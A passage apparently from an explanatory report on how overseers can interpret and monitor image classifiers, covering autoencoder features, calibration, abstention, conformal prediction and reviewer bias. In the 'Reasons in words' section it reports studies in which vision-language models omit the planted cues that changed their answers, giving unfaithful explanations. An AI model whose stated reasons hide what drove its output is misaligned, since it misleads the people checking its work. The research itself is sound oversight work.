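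Software can also name a feature by comparing its activity with a list of words, using a model such as CLIP that matches images to text. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, warn that comparing whole images may give the name "car" to a feature that responds to licence plates, so they compare small patches instead.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a feature as the set of inputs that activate it, and point out that this set need not match any human concept. One of their illustrations shows a set that includes both tigers and cars. Such a feature may represent something consistent within the network, but any short name for it will mislead an overseer about some images.

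Altering a feature tests its name more directly, because it can separate properties that always appear together in the images that activate it most strongly. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for which these images show birds with pale tails. The images alone don't show whether the feature responds to the tail's colour, the tail's pose or the bird's flight. The researchers increased the feature's activation inside the network and used a separate image generator to convert the altered activity back into a picture. The tail became whiter, which suggests that the feature responds to colour.

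To alter feature *k*, they change the activity h at each relevant position to

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_k w_k,

where z_k is the feature's value, w_k is its direction, and γ is the multiplier. A γ of 1 leaves the picture as it was, 0 removes the feature, and 2 doubles it. Adding only this change to the original activity keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the picture.

Gu and colleagues then measured how well different kinds of evidence explain a feature. A general-purpose AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, received an explanation of the feature and two similar photographs, and had to choose the one that activated the feature more. They ran the test with four sets of photographs and two vision networks. These are the results for one set of bird photographs and one of the networks, where guessing would score 50%:

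| Evidence about the feature | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% |
| Strongest images | 66.3% |
| Strongest images and altered pictures | 68.2% |
| Strongest and weakest images | 73.0% |
| Strongest and weakest images, and altered pictures | 74.8% |

Adding altered pictures to the strongest and weakest images helped in seven of the eight settings, but by less than two percentage points each time. Showing images that don't activate the feature helped more. Written descriptions did worse than the strongest images in all eight settings, which is a concern for anyone planning to give overseers a list of named features.

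The altered pictures are also imperfect evidence. When the researchers fed them back into the network, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Some of the visible changes may therefore come from the image generator or from neighbouring features.

### Are the features more than chance?

An autoencoder can rebuild a network's activity well without finding the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data whose true features they knew. They made each vector of 100 numbers by combining about 20 of 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four autoencoder designs all accounted for about 71% of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered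 43%. Missing the rare features is a serious problem for an auditor looking for a rare shortcut.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones, using language models instead of vision networks. In the closest comparison, each feature's direction was kept near its random starting point during training. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on how accurately another model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting topics such as sentiment with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72). They scored slightly better on changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

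These directions were not entirely random, because training could change them as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. That limit still allows a component 60% as long as the whole vector to point in a new direction, and with thousands of dimensions available, training can do a lot within it. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the fact-editing score fell from more than 0.7 to about 0.6 in another, but topic detection hardly suffered. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a topic by luck, so a feature that matches "chest drain" on a few hundred X-rays may mean very little.

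Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result for vision in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained autoencoders on the image vectors of two networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and compared the features with existing human labels for bird photographs (312 attributes, such as a striped breast) and everyday scenes (80 kinds of object). For each label, they searched for the combination of up to three features that best matched it. They measured the match with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into a number from 0 to 1.

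They also checked whether the matched features respond when the attribute itself changes. An image editor altered one attribute of a bird, such as turning a plain breast spotted, or removed one kind of object from a scene. This gave 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. If a feature really represents spots, it should switch on in the edited image, while a feature that merely goes with spotted species should not. The score is

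(average change in features matched to the added attribute) − (average change in features matched to the removed one),

where a feature counts as 1 if it is active and 0 if not. Trained autoencoders had clearly positive scores, and untrained ones were near zero. Several existing measures failed the same comparison. One measure, which checks whether similar images stay close together in the code, even rated the untrained autoencoder above the trained ones.

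These results contradict those of Korznikov and colleagues less than they appear to, because Klotz and colleagues used a baseline with no training at all, which is much easier to beat than one that is trained but kept near its starting point. Testing the partly random autoencoders on the edited image pairs would show how much of the favourable result depends on the baseline.

In the edited pairs, features matched to attributes that the editor had not targeted also switched on or off unintentionally, in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but the rate for birds is about one in five. Imperfect edits may have caused some of these changes. In a blind recheck of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, reviewers rejected 10.7%.

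Finding more features didn't reliably help. In one autoencoder design that used CLIP's vectors of birds, the match with human labels improved as the number of features grew to 2,048, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. With more features, there are more that happen to correlate with a label without representing it. Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate number, although the decline was milder for DINOv2, and one design responded better to edits as features were added. A simple classifier trained directly on CLIP's vectors matched the labels better than any autoencoder, so the autoencoders had missed information that the vectors contained.

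### Measures that disagree

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that a network's activity is a sum of many nearly independent directions, each corresponding to a concept people can understand. If this is true, an autoencoder with sparse codes and nearly perpendicular directions should also have understandable features.

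The researchers trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three designs, three networks and three sets of photographs. To measure how understandable a feature was, they divided each image into 16 squares and used a model to caption each square. They then gave a language model the captions and the feature's activity for five images, and it generated an explanation of what the feature responded to. Using only this explanation and the captions of ten other images, it predicted the feature's activity in each square. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the explanation didn't help.

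All 27 autoencoders reconstructed the activity well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variation, but their mean explanation scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. The other measures showed little correlation with each other or with the explanation scores. Only three pairs were strongly correlated, and two of those correlations were the opposite of what the hypothesis implies. For example, sparser codes tended to have less independent directions.

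Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores may partly reflect the captions, which lose detail. They also surveyed 16 people, who did the same task for two features, "branches" and "water". Across 14 images, the people's scores correlated with the language model's (0.62), but with so few images the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.87. The people did worse than the language model on both features, so a low score doesn't simply mean that software is bad at this task.

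Some of these autoencoders were also hardly sparse. About half of all features were active at a time in one design, and about 20% in the design that keeps only the largest values. The third design, with less than 1% active, had a mean explanation score of about 0.35, compared with 0.26 and 0.08 for the other two. Klotz and colleagues got their best results with 16 or 32 of 1,024 features active, or at most about 3%. The poor results of the keep-the-largest design in the study by Chiaburu and colleagues may therefore be due more to its settings than to the design itself.

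Even Klotz and colleagues' two scores agreed only some of the time. On birds, autoencoders that matched the human labels better also tended to respond better to edits. On everyday scenes, the scores were nearly uncorrelated for combinations of features and negatively correlated for single features. Both studies therefore support testing features in several ways rather than trusting an autoencoder because it reconstructs well.

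### Does the feature affect the label?

A feature can represent an aircraft's landing gear accurately and still not affect the label. The edited image pairs test whether changing the picture changes the feature, but explaining a wrong label also requires knowing whether the feature affects the label.

Sharma tested this for the eight aircraft features, using the 50 patches that activated each one most. Blurring the 3 by 3 block of positions around the patch changed the predicted aircraft in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random block elsewhere in the same image. Blurring only the patch changed the prediction in 1.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% for a random patch. But when Sharma set the feature to zero at every position, without altering the image, the prediction never changed. The score for the correct aircraft fell by an average of 0.098, compared with 4.503 when the block was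 blurred.

Sharma concludes that the features point to regions that matter, while the evidence inside the network is spread over many features. That seems right, but the comparison with random blocks is weaker evidence than it appears, because a random block may contain mostly sky or runway, whereas the feature's block nearly always contains part of the aircraft. Blurring a different part of the aircraft would have been a fairer control. The feature's block also covers up to 9 of the 49 positions, so blurring it disturbs everything the network has stored about that area.

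The result means that someone investigating a wrong label may name the most active feature and wrongly believe they have found the cause. To find it, they would have to suppress groups of related features until the label changed. Sharma suggests such group tests as future work.

Benou and Riklin Raviv compute the label directly from the autoencoder's features, as in a concept bottleneck model, but the features need no hand-labeled examples. Each feature's contribution to a label is its value multiplied by a known weight. A user can also suppress a feature in one part of the image and see whether the label changes. The features' influence on the label is therefore known, but their names may still be wrong. If the software has named the licence-plate feature "car", a user who suppresses "car" will actually be suppressing the licence-plate feature.

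### Reasons in words

A user can ask a general-purpose vision-language model to explain its label in ordinary language. If the model labels a chest image as possible pneumonia, its explanation might be that there is haze in the lower left lung. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, and it gives both the evidence and its location. But the model generates the explanation as it does any other text, by choosing likely words, and nothing in this process ensures that the explanation describes what determined the label.

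Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by adding a cue to the input and, when the cue changes the answer, checking whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose adding a small mark to 100 X-rays changes the label on 30 of them, and the model's explanation mentions the mark in 3 of those 30 cases. The other 27 explanations omit something that changed the label. If they cite haze instead, the haze may be real and may have contributed, but the label would have been different without the mark.

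In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models* (2025), Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi planted misleading cues in the wording of questions or in the images, and examined the reasoning that models wrote before answering. The models rarely mentioned subtle cues in the images, even when trained specifically to reason, but mentioned explicit cues in the text more often. Some models also reasoned correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gave another, which the researchers suggest could be a warning sign.

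This pattern is a problem for sensor data, where the images contain shortcuts such as lettering, borders and sharpness. The experiment shows that a model's failure to mention the letter in the corner is poor evidence that the letter didn't affect its answer. Because the cues were planted, the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful.

A stated reason can still be useful as a claim to check. If the model reports haze in the lower left lung and the radiologist sees none, the radiologist has good grounds to doubt the label. If the haze is there, the radiologist still has to judge whether it means pneumonia. An auditor can also edit the haze out of many such images. If the label stays the same and the stated reason changes, the label did not depend on the haze.

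## Measuring a classifier's doubt

Even if an overseer can't find out why a classifier chose a label, it helps to know how likely the label is to be wrong, because the overseer could then check only the doubtful labels. Several methods estimate this likelihood. They help direct a person's attention, but none reliably catches the errors that a classifier makes with high confidence.

### Scores and calibration

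The simplest signal of doubt is the classifier's own score. When a network chooses one category from a list, it usually applies the same softmax formula as CLIP to its last layer's outputs, and developers treat the largest share as the network's confidence in its label. When a system scores each finding separately, as the Thai chest X-ray software does, developers can use the margin, the distance between the score and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.30, scores of 0.28 and 0.33 both have small margins, although only 0.33 produces a flag. In the three-site X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, the margin and a mirroring check together separated correct flags from wrong ones better than heat maps did.

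A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(label is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Of 100 labels with a confidence of 80%, about 80 should be right. Nobody can check this for a single label, which is simply right or wrong. As Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explains, measuring calibration takes a whole set of cases. The usual method sorts the cases into groups by confidence and computes

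calibration error = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of cases in group m and n is the total. Suppose a classifier labels 100 X-rays. For 60 of them its average confidence is 95%, but only 51 labels (85%) are right. For the other 40 its average confidence is 70%, and 26 labels (65%) are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points, and the classifier is overconfident in both groups.

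Training can make a network overconfident. Once the network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the value of the error formula by pushing the correct category's share closer to 1. The network's confidence then rises above its accuracy on new images. Guo and colleagues found that they could correct most of this overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the last layer's outputs by a single constant T before applying the softmax. T has the same role as τ in CLIP's formula.

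Developers choose T using labeled images kept out of training. If the outputs for pneumonia, fluid and no finding are 4, 2 and 1, the shares at T = 1 are 84%, 11% and 4%. At T = 2 they are 63%, 23% and 14%. For one network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, choosing T this way cut the calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%.

Temperature scaling never changes the label. With only two categories, it also keeps the cases in the same order from most to least certain, so it can't help an overseer decide which to check first. It matters when someone reads the percentage itself, or when a hospital sets a rule such as "check everything below 90%".

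The finding that networks are overconfident is partly out of date. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image models and found that the newest designs were among the best calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three more recent designs were underconfident on familiar photographs. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. But the same adjustment could increase the error on badly corrupted photographs. For a network called EVA, the increase was 0.034 at the highest level of corruption.

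These results don't fully carry over to medicine. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on skin images and corrupted the test images, calibration worsened as accuracy fell, as it does for older networks on photographs. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that open vision-language models were overconfident on questions about medical images, and that larger models were no better. A hospital therefore needs to measure calibration on its own images.

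A change in the base rate alone can make a classifier's scores inaccurate. Suppose a score of 50% is accurate at a hospital where 20% of patients are ill. At a second hospital only 2% are ill, but the images of ill patients look the same as at the first, and so do those of healthy patients. The odds of illness before seeing the image are 20:80 at the first hospital and 2:98 at the second, lower by a factor of about 12. A score of 50% at the second hospital therefore corresponds to about an 8% chance of illness.

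Even a well-calibrated classifier's confidence may not help identify its errors. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a classifier with 90% accuracy that reports 90% confidence for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

### Agreement across copies and networks

Another way to estimate doubt is to check whether small changes to the input change the label. The software makes copies of an X-ray that are mirrored, slightly rotated or a little brighter, and runs the classifier on each. If a small change in brightness changes the label from "pneumonia" to "fluid", the evidence for either label is weak. Video needs no artificial copies, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. The changing labels before the Tempe crash were a warning of such doubt.

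Developers can also train several networks on the same data, starting from different random weights. They use the average score as the output and the disagreement as a sign of doubt. Suppose five networks estimate the chance of pneumonia in one X-ray as 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, while for another X-ray all five give 0.58. Both averages are 0.58. The split on the first X-ray suggests what researchers call model uncertainty, meaning that the training data didn't determine how to classify this kind of image, so more examples might help. The five middling scores on the second suggest data uncertainty, meaning that the image itself is ambiguous, so a CT scan would probably help more than further training.

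A group of networks, called an ensemble, tends to handle degraded images better. In an experiment that Valdenegro-Toro reproduces, calibration worsened for every method as the corruption increased, but least for ensembles. However, an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computing as one network.

Agreement is weak evidence when the networks share a mistake. For example, all five may have learned to detect chest drains instead of pneumothorax. The drain is still there in the mirrored copy, so that check won't expose the problem either.

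### Handing over the least certain cases

A system can use any of these signals to decide when to withhold a label and leave the decision to a person, which is called abstention. The developer ranks the cases by confidence and chooses how many the software will keep. In this invented example with ten cases, the last column gives the error rate if the software keeps that case and every case above it:

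| Confidence | Label | Error rate among kept cases |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | right | 0% |
| 98% | wrong | 50% |
| 96% | right | 33% |
| 94% | right | 25% |
| 91% | right | 20% |
| 85% | right | 17% |
| 78% | right | 14% |
| 70% | wrong | 25% |
| 62% | right | 22% |
| 55% | wrong | 30% |

If the software keeps everything, 30% of the labels are wrong. If it hands over the three least certain cases, it removes two errors and leaves one among the seven it keeps (14%). Handing over more cases then raises the error rate, because the software gives away correct labels while keeping the error it made with 98% confidence. Developers plot the error rate against the share of cases kept. With thousands of cases the curve would be smoother, but confident errors would still keep the error rate above zero.

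The 14% also leaves out the person's mistakes. If the person gets one in five of the difficult cases wrong, the expected number of errors for the ten cases is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the combined error rate is 16%.

Dutch researchers led by Sarah Verboom tested abstention on more than 40,000 past mammography exams. Their model gave each exam a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of its uncertainty. HealthDay's *AI Mammography Interpretation Model With Uncertainty Quantifications Can Reduce Radiologist Workload* (2025) reports that the model decided whether to call a woman back when this uncertainty was low enough, and two radiologists read the exam otherwise. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, this procedure would have reduced the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the rates of recall or cancer detection.

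The model performed worse on exams with uncertain predictions. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* gives an AUROC of 0.96 for exams with certain predictions and 0.87 for the rest. The team tried eight measures of uncertainty, and *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that the simpler ones to compute did at least as well as the more demanding ones, which is encouraging for hospitals with modest computers. But the study reused old exams, so it can't show how radiologists would perform if they saw only the uncertain 61.9%. Those exams may also take longer to read than average, which would make the time saved less than 38%.

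Abstention differs from sorting patients by risk, because a model can be very sure that a patient is at high risk. The Swedish MASAI trial sorted patients by risk, using an AI risk score to determine whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram.

### Learning to defer

Ranking by the classifier's confidence ignores whether the person is likely to do any better. Learning to defer takes this into account by also estimating, for each input, how likely the person is to be right. Ignoring the cost of the person's time, the system hands over a case when

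P(person is right | input) > P(classifier is right | input).

Suppose a radiologist has time for only one of two X-rays:

| | Classifier is right | Radiologist is right |
|---|---|---|
| Faint atelectasis | 70% | 60% |
| Unusual implant | 85% | 98% |

Ordinary abstention hands over the atelectasis because the classifier is less confident about it, so the expected number of correct answers is 0.60 + 0.85 = 1.45. Learning to defer hands over the implant instead, which raises the expected number to 0.70 + 0.98 = 1.68. The example is plausible, since the radiologists in the Cambridge study by Fytas and colleagues hardly agreed about atelectasis.

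To learn where the radiologist is weak, the system needs past cases that have both the radiologist's answer and a reliable label. Few hospitals have many of these for rare conditions. Radiologists also differ, so a system fitted to one may send the wrong cases to another, and the estimates can go out of date as radiologists gain experience or change how they work. Abstention doesn't need this data, so it is more practical for most hospitals, even though learning to defer is better in principle.

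### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct label. It works with any trained classifier, even an inaccurate one. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits Vladimir Vovk and collaborators with pioneering the method in the 1990s.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version. A developer collects labeled cases that the network didn't see in training, called calibration cases, and gives each a score:

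s = 1 − (softmax share of the correct label).

A high score means that the network gave the correct label little weight. To set the cut-off for an error allowance of α, the developer sorts the scores of the n calibration cases from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 cases and an allowance of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.

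Suppose that score is 0.85. For each new X-ray, the software returns every label whose score (1 minus its share) is at most 0.85, which means every label with a share of at least 15%. If the shares are 55% for pneumonia, 30% for fluid, 10% for atelectasis and 5% for no finding, the software returns "pneumonia or fluid". A clear image might get one label and a confusing one might get four, so a larger set indicates more doubt.

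The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α,

which is 90% here. It requires the 99 calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Cases drawn at random from the same population meet this condition. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains why the guarantee follows. The new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores, and the correct label passes the cut-off if the rank is 90 or lower. If no scores are tied, the probability is exactly 90%. Nothing in the argument depends on the network being accurate. A poor network just produces large sets.

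The 90% is an average over many possible draws of calibration cases and new patients. A hospital has only one batch of calibration cases, which may be unrepresentative by chance. With 99 cases, the share of future prediction sets that contain the correct label follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, so it usually falls between about 83% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically narrows the range to 88–92%.

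Averaging over patients can hide a complete failure for one group. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the prediction sets always contain the correct label for group A and never for group B, they still contain it for 90% of people overall. A rare disease creates the same problem. If 1% of patients have a pneumothorax, software that always returns "no pneumothorax" is right 99% of the time and misses every case.

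Developers can restore the guarantee for each group or each disease by calculating a separate cut-off for it. They must collect enough calibration cases of each kind, and the guarantee covers only the groups they defined. No method can guarantee 90% for every individual patient without further assumptions.

A radiologist could also misread the guarantee when the software returns a single label. Suppose 50 of 100 sets contain one label and 8 of those labels are wrong, while 2 of the 50 larger sets omit the correct label. The overall error rate is 10%, as guaranteed, but 16% of the single labels are wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking the error rate separately for sets of different sizes, which would reveal the difference.

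The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. If a new scanner makes images blurrier, the network may give correct labels smaller shares than it did for the calibration cases. The new scores then tend to rank near the top, and more than 10% of them exceed the cut-off. Collecting new calibration cases fixes the problem, but the software gives no warning, so someone first has to notice the change. The guarantee also covers only the label on record. If a program extracted the calibration labels from radiologists' reports, then 90% of the time the sets will contain what the report would have recorded, which may not be what the patient has.

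### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on chest X-rays will give a label to a photograph of a cat, because the softmax always divides 100% of the probability among the network's categories. A detector of unfamiliar input is meant to reject such images. It scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score might be the network's uncertainty, or the distance between the network's internal activations for the input and those for the nearest training images.

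The cat is a far case and fairly easy to detect. Near cases, such as a child's X-ray sent to a network trained on adults' X-rays, are harder to detect and matter more in a hospital. But even far cases can go undetected. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. The network's uncertainty was generally higher for clothing than for digits, but it labeled some clothing as digits with very low uncertainty, and its uncertainty was high for some real digits.

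General-purpose models have similar trouble. In an example that Valdenegro-Toro cites, researchers showed Anthropic's model Claude increasingly blurred versions of a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto and asked where it was taken. At the strongest levels of blur, the model answered Lake Como in Italy. Its stated confidence never fell below 60% and didn't track whether the answer was right.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting wrong labels. A classifier may label an unusual X-ray correctly or mislabel an ordinary one, so a detector that flags unusual inputs can raise many needless alarms and still miss errors on ordinary ones.

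### A monitor for driving conditions

Some monitors track the conditions around a classifier instead of its output. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), Salvi, Trapp and Weiss describe one they built for a camera system that detects objects on the road. They used a public collection of driving images with notes on the weather, road type and time of day. They added measurements such as brightness and contrast, and recorded whether the detector had missed an object in each image.

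From 6,127 images, their software learned ten rules. Each has a typical example, or prototype, and predicts whether the detector is reliable under similar conditions. The rules are "fuzzy" because conditions can match a prototype to any degree between 0 and 1:

match = 1 / (1 + d² / σ²),

where d is the distance from the prototype and σ describes how widely that group of images is spread. Conditions identical to the prototype give a match of 1, and those at a distance of σ give 0.5.

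Two of the ten prototypes indicated unreliable detection. One was a clear night on a city street with very low brightness and contrast, and the other was an overcast day on a city street with particular values of brightness, contrast and clearness. The researchers excluded these conditions from the situations in which a car could use the detector. They then tested the rules as a live monitor on new images from the permitted conditions, alongside other monitors, including one that raised alarms at random:

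| Monitor | Warnings when the detector had missed something | Needless warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% of images | 23.6% of images |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 1.4% |

The fuzzy rules caught the fewest misses of any monitor in the test, flagging only about 4% of the images in which the detector had missed something. They caught none of the hazardous misses. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the rules increased safety more than other monitors did. Their advantage is that they seldom interrupt the drive for no reason.

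Salvi and colleagues argue that the gain was small because they had already excluded the worst conditions. This is plausible for hazardous misses, which occurred in only about 0.5% of the images, but it doesn't explain the result for misses in general, because the detector still missed something in around 40% of the images.

The readable rules may be more useful before a journey than during one. An engineer can use "not on dark city streets at night" to decide where a car may drive itself, and a driver can learn it in advance. The daytime rule is much less helpful because it uses a contrast score of 3.284, which people can't judge by eye.

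### Three zones for mammograms

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a framework that shows radiologists how uncertain the software's predictions are. It was presented at the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) meeting in December 2026. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, explained that standard software gives a cancer score with no indication of how far to trust it. The framework places each mammogram in one of three zones. The software's prediction is reliable enough to use in the rule-in zone, where it predicts cancer, and in the rule-out zone, where it predicts no cancer. In the uncertain zone, the framework advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement.

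The researchers compared reading with this framework, reading with standard AI and reading unaided. Negative predictive value is the share of mammograms judged clear that really are clear:

| | Mean sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| Three zones | 95.0% | 94.6% |

The article's summary gives the framework's sensitivity as 93%, not 95%. The researchers found no statistically significant differences in specificity, precision or AUROC.

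The gain in sensitivity is very large, but it is too early to rely on it. The unaided figures imply that about a third of the mammograms judged clear showed cancer, so probably around half of the test cases were cancers. In real screening, more than 99% of mammograms show no cancer, so the negative predictive value would be above 99% even for the unaided readers. Readers may also behave differently when cancer is as common as it was in this test.

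A big rise in sensitivity without a clear change in AUROC could mean that readers simply became more willing to call a case suspicious. Specificity should then fall, but a small study could miss the drop, and Hall doesn't report how many radiologists or mammograms the study included. Bahl calls for larger studies and tests in varied screening populations.

### Confident errors

The three-zone design, like every form of abstention, depends on the software's high-confidence predictions being correct. Minderer and colleagues warn that skipping human review because of a confident but wrong prediction could be disastrous.

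Shortcuts are a likely source of such errors. Suppose a COVID-19 network, like those DeGrave and colleagues examined, responds to the lettering on an X-ray, and a healthy patient's image has lettering that the network associates with COVID-19. The softmax share for COVID-19 may be close to 100%. Other networks trained on the same images may give the same label, and the X-ray resembles the training images because similar lettering was common in them. A conformal set may contain only the wrong label. These checks fail together because they all depend on the same training data.

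*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven models that reconstruct scenes in three dimensions. Their confidence scores were useful for ranking errors within an image, but the models were most overconfident where their scores were highest. Classifiers may behave differently because they assign labels instead of estimating shapes, but the result is a reason to test their most confident predictions separately.

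The most direct way to measure confident errors is to send a random sample of the confident cases to people who label them without seeing the software's output. If 1% of the confident labels are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about three errors, and the chance of finding none is about 5%. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the sample needs about 3,000 cases to keep that chance at 5%. An auditor needs to do this check, because a reader who receives only the doubtful cases will never see the confident errors.

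## How a suggested label and its explanation affect a human reviewer

People who see a classifier's label before making up their own minds tend to move towards it, whether it is right or wrong. This raises their accuracy if the classifier is good enough. Most experiments have found that heat maps do little to help reviewers tell wrong labels from correct ones. The remedies researchers have tried during review have had mixed results, and some take up much of the time the software saves.

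### Discriminability and the decision criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study uncertain judgements, separates how well people can see a difference from how readily they report it. In the standard model, each mammogram looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Mammograms with cancer look more suspicious on average, but some healthy ones look worse than some with cancer. The reviewer reports cancer when the level of suspicion exceeds a personal cut-off, called the decision criterion, which works like a classifier's threshold.

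Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from the two kinds of mammogram. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) measures it in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 is guessing. Many papers call d′ "sensitivity", but it is not the share of real cases flagged. Researchers estimate d′ and the criterion c from two shares:

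d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of cancers that the reviewer reports, F is the share of healthy mammograms that the reviewer reports as cancer, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A negative c means the reviewer reports cancer readily, and a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to report it.

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1.5 and half the mammograms show cancer. In this invented example, the software's label moves the criterion by 0.75 in either direction:

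| Software's label | c | Cancers reported | Healthy mammograms reported | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 77% | 23% | 1.5 |
| cancer | −0.75 | 93% | 50% | 1.5 |
| healthy | 0.75 | 50% | 7% | 1.5 |

The reviewer is right about 93% of the time when the suggested label is correct, 50% when it is wrong and 77% when there is no label. The reviewer's ability to see cancer is the same in all three cases. If the software is right 90% of the time, the reviewer using it is right 89% of the time, which is better than the reviewer alone and slightly worse than the software alone. If the software is right less than about 63% of the time, the reviewer would do better without it.

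Some movement towards the label is sensible. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best criterion. It is expressed as a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times likelier the impression must be with cancer than without it before the reviewer should report cancer:

β = [P(healthy) / P(cancer)] × [(V_clear + C_false alarm) / (V_hit + C_miss)],

where V stands for the value of a correct answer and C for the cost of a mistake. A flag from reliable software makes cancer more probable, which lowers β. The best reviewer therefore uses two criteria, one for each label, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) points out.

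With equal values and costs, and software that is right 90% of the time, β is 1/9 after a "cancer" label and 9 after a "healthy" one. The ideal reviewer in the example would move the criterion by about 1.46 and be right 91% of the time, but would catch only 24% of the software's mistakes. If d′ rose to 2.5, the ideal reviewer would be right 95% of the time and catch 64% of the mistakes. So people who often follow wrong advice aren't necessarily careless, and an explanation meant to help them catch errors has to raise their d′. These figures assume that the software and the reviewer make mistakes independently. If the same faint cancers fool both, the reviewer will catch fewer of the software's mistakes.

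According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), two systems can leave people equally accurate but shift their decision criteria differently, so a study that reports only accuracy can miss these shifts. Shifts in criteria may also affect d′, which is meant to measure only how well people can tell targets from non-targets. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, d′ fell when airport screeners followed an instruction to report threats more readily.

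### Labels on pairs of faces

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured both quantities. They asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to rate pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" they were different people to "absolutely certain" they were the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and read that it came from a computer or a human. Each pair carried one label for half of the volunteers in a group and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels were correct half the time.

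The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale, for instance from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched. Discriminability was the same with and without labels, which counts against an earlier study's suggestion that labels draw attention away from the faces, since that should have lowered discriminability. The source of the label made no difference, although the volunteers said they trusted computers more than people to identify someone.

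This is good evidence that a label alone can shift the criterion. But the volunteers were not trained examiners, and both faces were clearly visible. A radiologist often has to find the abnormality first, so a label can do harm in more ways.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

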